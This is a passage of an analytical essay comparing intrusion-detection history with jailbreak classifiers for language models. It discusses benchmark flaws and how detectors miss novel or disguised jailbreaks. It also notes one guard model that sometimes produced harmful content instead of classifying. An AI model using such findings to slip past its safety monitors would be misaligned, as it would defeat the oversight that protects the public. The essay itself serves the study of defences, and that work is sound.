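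These figures show that organizations now discover many serious intrusions without outside help, usually after the attacker has been inside for days or weeks. They don't give a catch rate, because they leave out two groups of attacks. Leaving out intrusions that nobody has discovered makes detection look better than it is, while leaving out attacks that a detector stopped too early for anyone to need Mandiant makes it look worse.

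Detecting an attacker after two weeks can still be useful against a spy who planned to stay for a year, but not against someone who needs only one answer from a language model. Network defenders also have less time than they used to in some cases. Criminals who specialize in breaking in often hand their access to a second group, which does the serious damage. Mandiant found that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No analyst can respond that quickly, so defenders who rely on analysts also need automatic blocking to give them time.

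### Why machine learning rarely found new attacks

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators used so few of the many machine-learning methods that researchers had published for anomaly detection. Their main explanation is that machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity and treats everything else as suspicious. That works only if the training data cover nearly all the normal activity that could occur, which is the "closed world" of the title.

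That assumption is a poor fit for networks, because even basic properties of traffic, such as its volume and the mix of programs in use, can vary greatly over short periods without any attack. Mistakes also do more harm than they would in an online shop, where a customer simply ignores a bad book recommendation. A false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be disastrous.

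Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between what an anomaly detector reports and what its operator needs to know. The detector reports that some activity is unusual, and the operator has to decide whether it is harmful, which often depends on what the operator's organization allows.

Jailbreak classifiers avoid some of these problems because, like spam filters, they train on both harmful and harmless examples. Their flags also have a clearer meaning, for example that an exchange appears to concern chemical weapons. Sommer and Paxson advised designers to look for one well-defined kind of attack instead of anything abnormal, and Anthropic's classifiers follow that advice by covering only a few subjects. A disguise unlike anything in the training examples is still difficult to detect, because the classifier must again recognize something new.

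They also complained that researchers lacked good test data. The main public datasets were about ten years old by then and came from a simulated network.

### The DARPA evaluations and their critics

Lincoln Laboratory had created that network for its DARPA tests in 1998 and 1999. Recordings of a real network would have exposed private e-mail, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base. Programs imitated secretaries, managers and programmers sending mail and browsing the web, while the testers attacked a few real computers on the same network.

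*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second round. Eight research groups tuned their systems on three weeks of labeled data, then searched two weeks of unlabeled data containing about 200 attacks of 58 types. At no more than 10 false alarms a day, the best system in each category caught an average of 72% of old attacks that the testers had made no effort to hide, but only 19% of new ones. No system caught any attack from ten of the 58 types. Many of the systems relied on rules for known attacks, which didn't match new attacks or even altered versions of old ones.

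*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) is a long critique, mostly of the first round. Its most serious objection was that nobody had shown the simulated harmless traffic would set off false alarms the way real traffic does. Real networks carry many malformed but harmless packets, and the simulation seemed to have left them out.

The simulated base also carried little traffic, averaging 411 megabytes a day in 1999, or about 38 kilobits a second. McHugh reports about 10 megabits a second at an engineering school with roughly 1,000 machines. If false alarms increased in proportion to traffic, 10 a day on the simulated base would become about 2,600 a day at the school. Lippmann and colleagues reply that their traffic matched measurements from a small Air Force base, and they acknowledge that large sites had much more.

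McHugh also criticized the mix of attacks. The testers had used similar numbers of each broad kind, although scans for weaknesses were by far the most common in practice, so an average over all the attacks was a poor measure of performance on a real network. Nearly half of the attacks on particular machines had the same target, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring most of the network, though McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing so. But McHugh accepted the finding that the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks, because it hardly depended on the background traffic.

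Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how much the simulation could distort results. They wrote a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte of each packet that opened a connection, and raised an alarm if that byte had a value that hadn't appeared in training. The best version, which checked one part of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms over the two weeks. That detection rate was about as good as those of the leading systems in the original evaluation. When they mixed in real traffic from a university server, the detector caught no attacks.

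The detector had relied on a quirk of the simulation. Only 29 outside addresses had opened connections in the harmless training data, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. An unfamiliar address was therefore a good sign of an attack on the simulated base, but on a real web server it usually belongs to a new visitor.

Data mining researchers kept using a dataset derived from the DARPA data even after this. Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, urged them to stop and asked journals to reject papers that relied on it alone. Brugger's tests suggested that the original DARPA data could still be used to measure how many attacks a detector caught, but that any false alarm figures from it were meaningless.

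### Known jailbreaks as a benchmark

Most public tests of jailbreak detectors also use fixed collections. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these detectors, takes its test prompts from six public datasets and counts how often the jailbreaks get past both the detector and the model. Its prompts include 600 jailbreaks that each span several messages and 315 written in Bengali. As with the DARPA attacks, an average over such a collection depends on how many of each kind the researchers chose, and that mix may not match what attackers send.

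Detectors can also learn accidental features of these collections, much as Mahoney and Chan's detector did. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin trained probes on prompts from 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A probe could do well by learning which dataset a prompt came from, for instance by treating anything formatted like an office e-mail as harmless. To check for this, Fomin left out one dataset at a time during training, then tested the probe on it. With one Llama model, the probe scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time in the usual test, but only 91.2% of the time on datasets it hadn't seen. Probes on the other three models tested in full also did worse on unseen datasets, and standard corrections didn't close the gap.

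The DARPA results on new attacks also have a parallel in jailbreak detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public detectors on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. The most accurate detector overall, Qwen3Guard, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones.

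That comparison exaggerates the drop, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were. A detector that let everything through would score about 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. But the mix can't explain the whole drop, since Qwen3Guard must have caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Many of the new prompts were disguised as research or business requests, so they may also have been harder to recognize whether or not the detector had seen similar ones. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models had the smallest drop, but it sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the request.

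*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. ProtectAI's detector got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data and a zero on 200 prompts it hadn't seen. *GuardNet* takes this as evidence of memorization. But ProtectAI designed the detector to catch prompt injection, and the 200 prompts are plain harmful and harmless requests, so it may have failed because the task was different.

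AI companies can avoid the worst flaw of the DARPA tests by measuring refusals on live traffic, as Anthropic did with its production cascade. Outside researchers usually can't, for the same privacy reasons that led Lincoln Laboratory to simulate a base's network traffic. They have to rely on public datasets, which are probably better for showing that a detector is weak than that it is strong.

### Where the two fields differ

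To assess how well the lessons of intrusion detection apply to jailbreak detection, the table compares the two fields on eight points. The fourth column shows how each difference affects the case for jailbreak detectors, relative to what the history of intrusion detection alone would suggest.

| Point of comparison | Intrusion detection | Jailbreak detection | Effect on the case for jailbreak detectors | Strength of the evidence |
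|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the protected system | The organization runs software that others wrote | One company often trains both the model and its detectors | Stronger | Moderate |
| Response to a flag | Often only an alarm | Usually a refusal or a substitute answer | Stronger for single answers | Strong on the difference, moderate on its effect |
| Cost of a false alarm | An analyst's time, or lost business if the system blocks | A lost or weaker answer | Stronger for refusals, but not for closing accounts | Moderate |
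| Variety of normal traffic | Wide, within loose technical standards | Almost any text in any language | Weaker, especially for broad detectors | Moderate |
| Identity of users | Staff are known, outsiders often aren't | Account holders, mostly strangers | Unclear | Weak |
| Speed of repair | Each customer has to install a fix | The company updates one service | Stronger | Weak |
| Help an attacker needs | One way in, then many more steps | Anything from one answer to hundreds | Stronger against novices, not against experts | Weak |
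| Unguarded alternatives | Another way in, or another victim | Another model | Weaker | Moderate |

The largest advantage AI companies have is probably that they control the system they are protecting. A company can read its own model's activations or retrain it, while the monitors Ptacek and Newsham studied could only predict what a distant computer would do. Anthropic's tests of its activation probe support this, but adaptive attackers have evaded other probes. The advantage disappears when a company releases a model for anyone to download, since users can run it without the detectors.

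An AI company can block more freely than the banks that distrusted intrusion prevention, because most refusals do the user little harm. This difference may shrink as people give models longer jobs, since stopping an agent halfway through a day's work does more harm than refusing one question.

Fomin's results and the poor performance of some detectors on real traffic both suggest that the variety of ordinary language makes it at least as hard to characterize as network traffic. Anthropic's low refusal rate is evidence that a detector can handle this variety if it covers only a few subjects, but it isn't evidence about detectors meant to catch every kind of harm.

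Either network defenders or model companies could find it easier to trace an alarm to a person. Security analysts can more easily check with the person behind an alarm if it is a colleague. But a request to a commercial model normally comes from an account that the company can close, whereas a network attacker may send traffic through other people's computers. Knowing who a colleague claims to be isn't always enough, since Mandiant's long-running cases include North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities.

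Software companies often begin repairs too late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before a fix is available, and customers still have to install it. When an AI company retrains a classifier, every user of its service gets the new version at once. But few cases are documented, and the best known, Fable 5, took about two weeks. A retrained classifier may also miss a variation of the same jailbreak, whereas a software patch can remove a flaw for good.

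An intruder who gets into a network still has to find valuable data, gain access to it and copy it out, and each step gives the defender another chance to catch them. A novice who needs many correct answers from a model also gives the defender many chances, but an expert may need only one answer and do the rest of the work where the AI company can't see it. The evidence for this comparison is weak because it comes mostly from imagined projects, such as Sharma and colleagues' ten-step example, rather than from observed attackers.

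Attackers in both fields go where the defenses are weaker. Phishing e-mails, which trick people into giving attackers access, started 14% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024 but 6% in 2025. Kutscher credits better automated controls and says attackers turned to phone calls instead, which accounted for 11%. For language models, the evidence is FAR.AI's finding that some leading models are far cheaper to jailbreak than others.

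But when attackers move elsewhere, the consequences differ between the two fields. A bank that keeps thieves out of its network protects its customers' money even if the thieves rob another bank. A model's refusal to give an attacker weapon instructions protects no one if the attacker gets the same instructions from a different model. The layers around a model therefore prevent such harm only to the extent that the model can give an attacker help that less guarded models can't.
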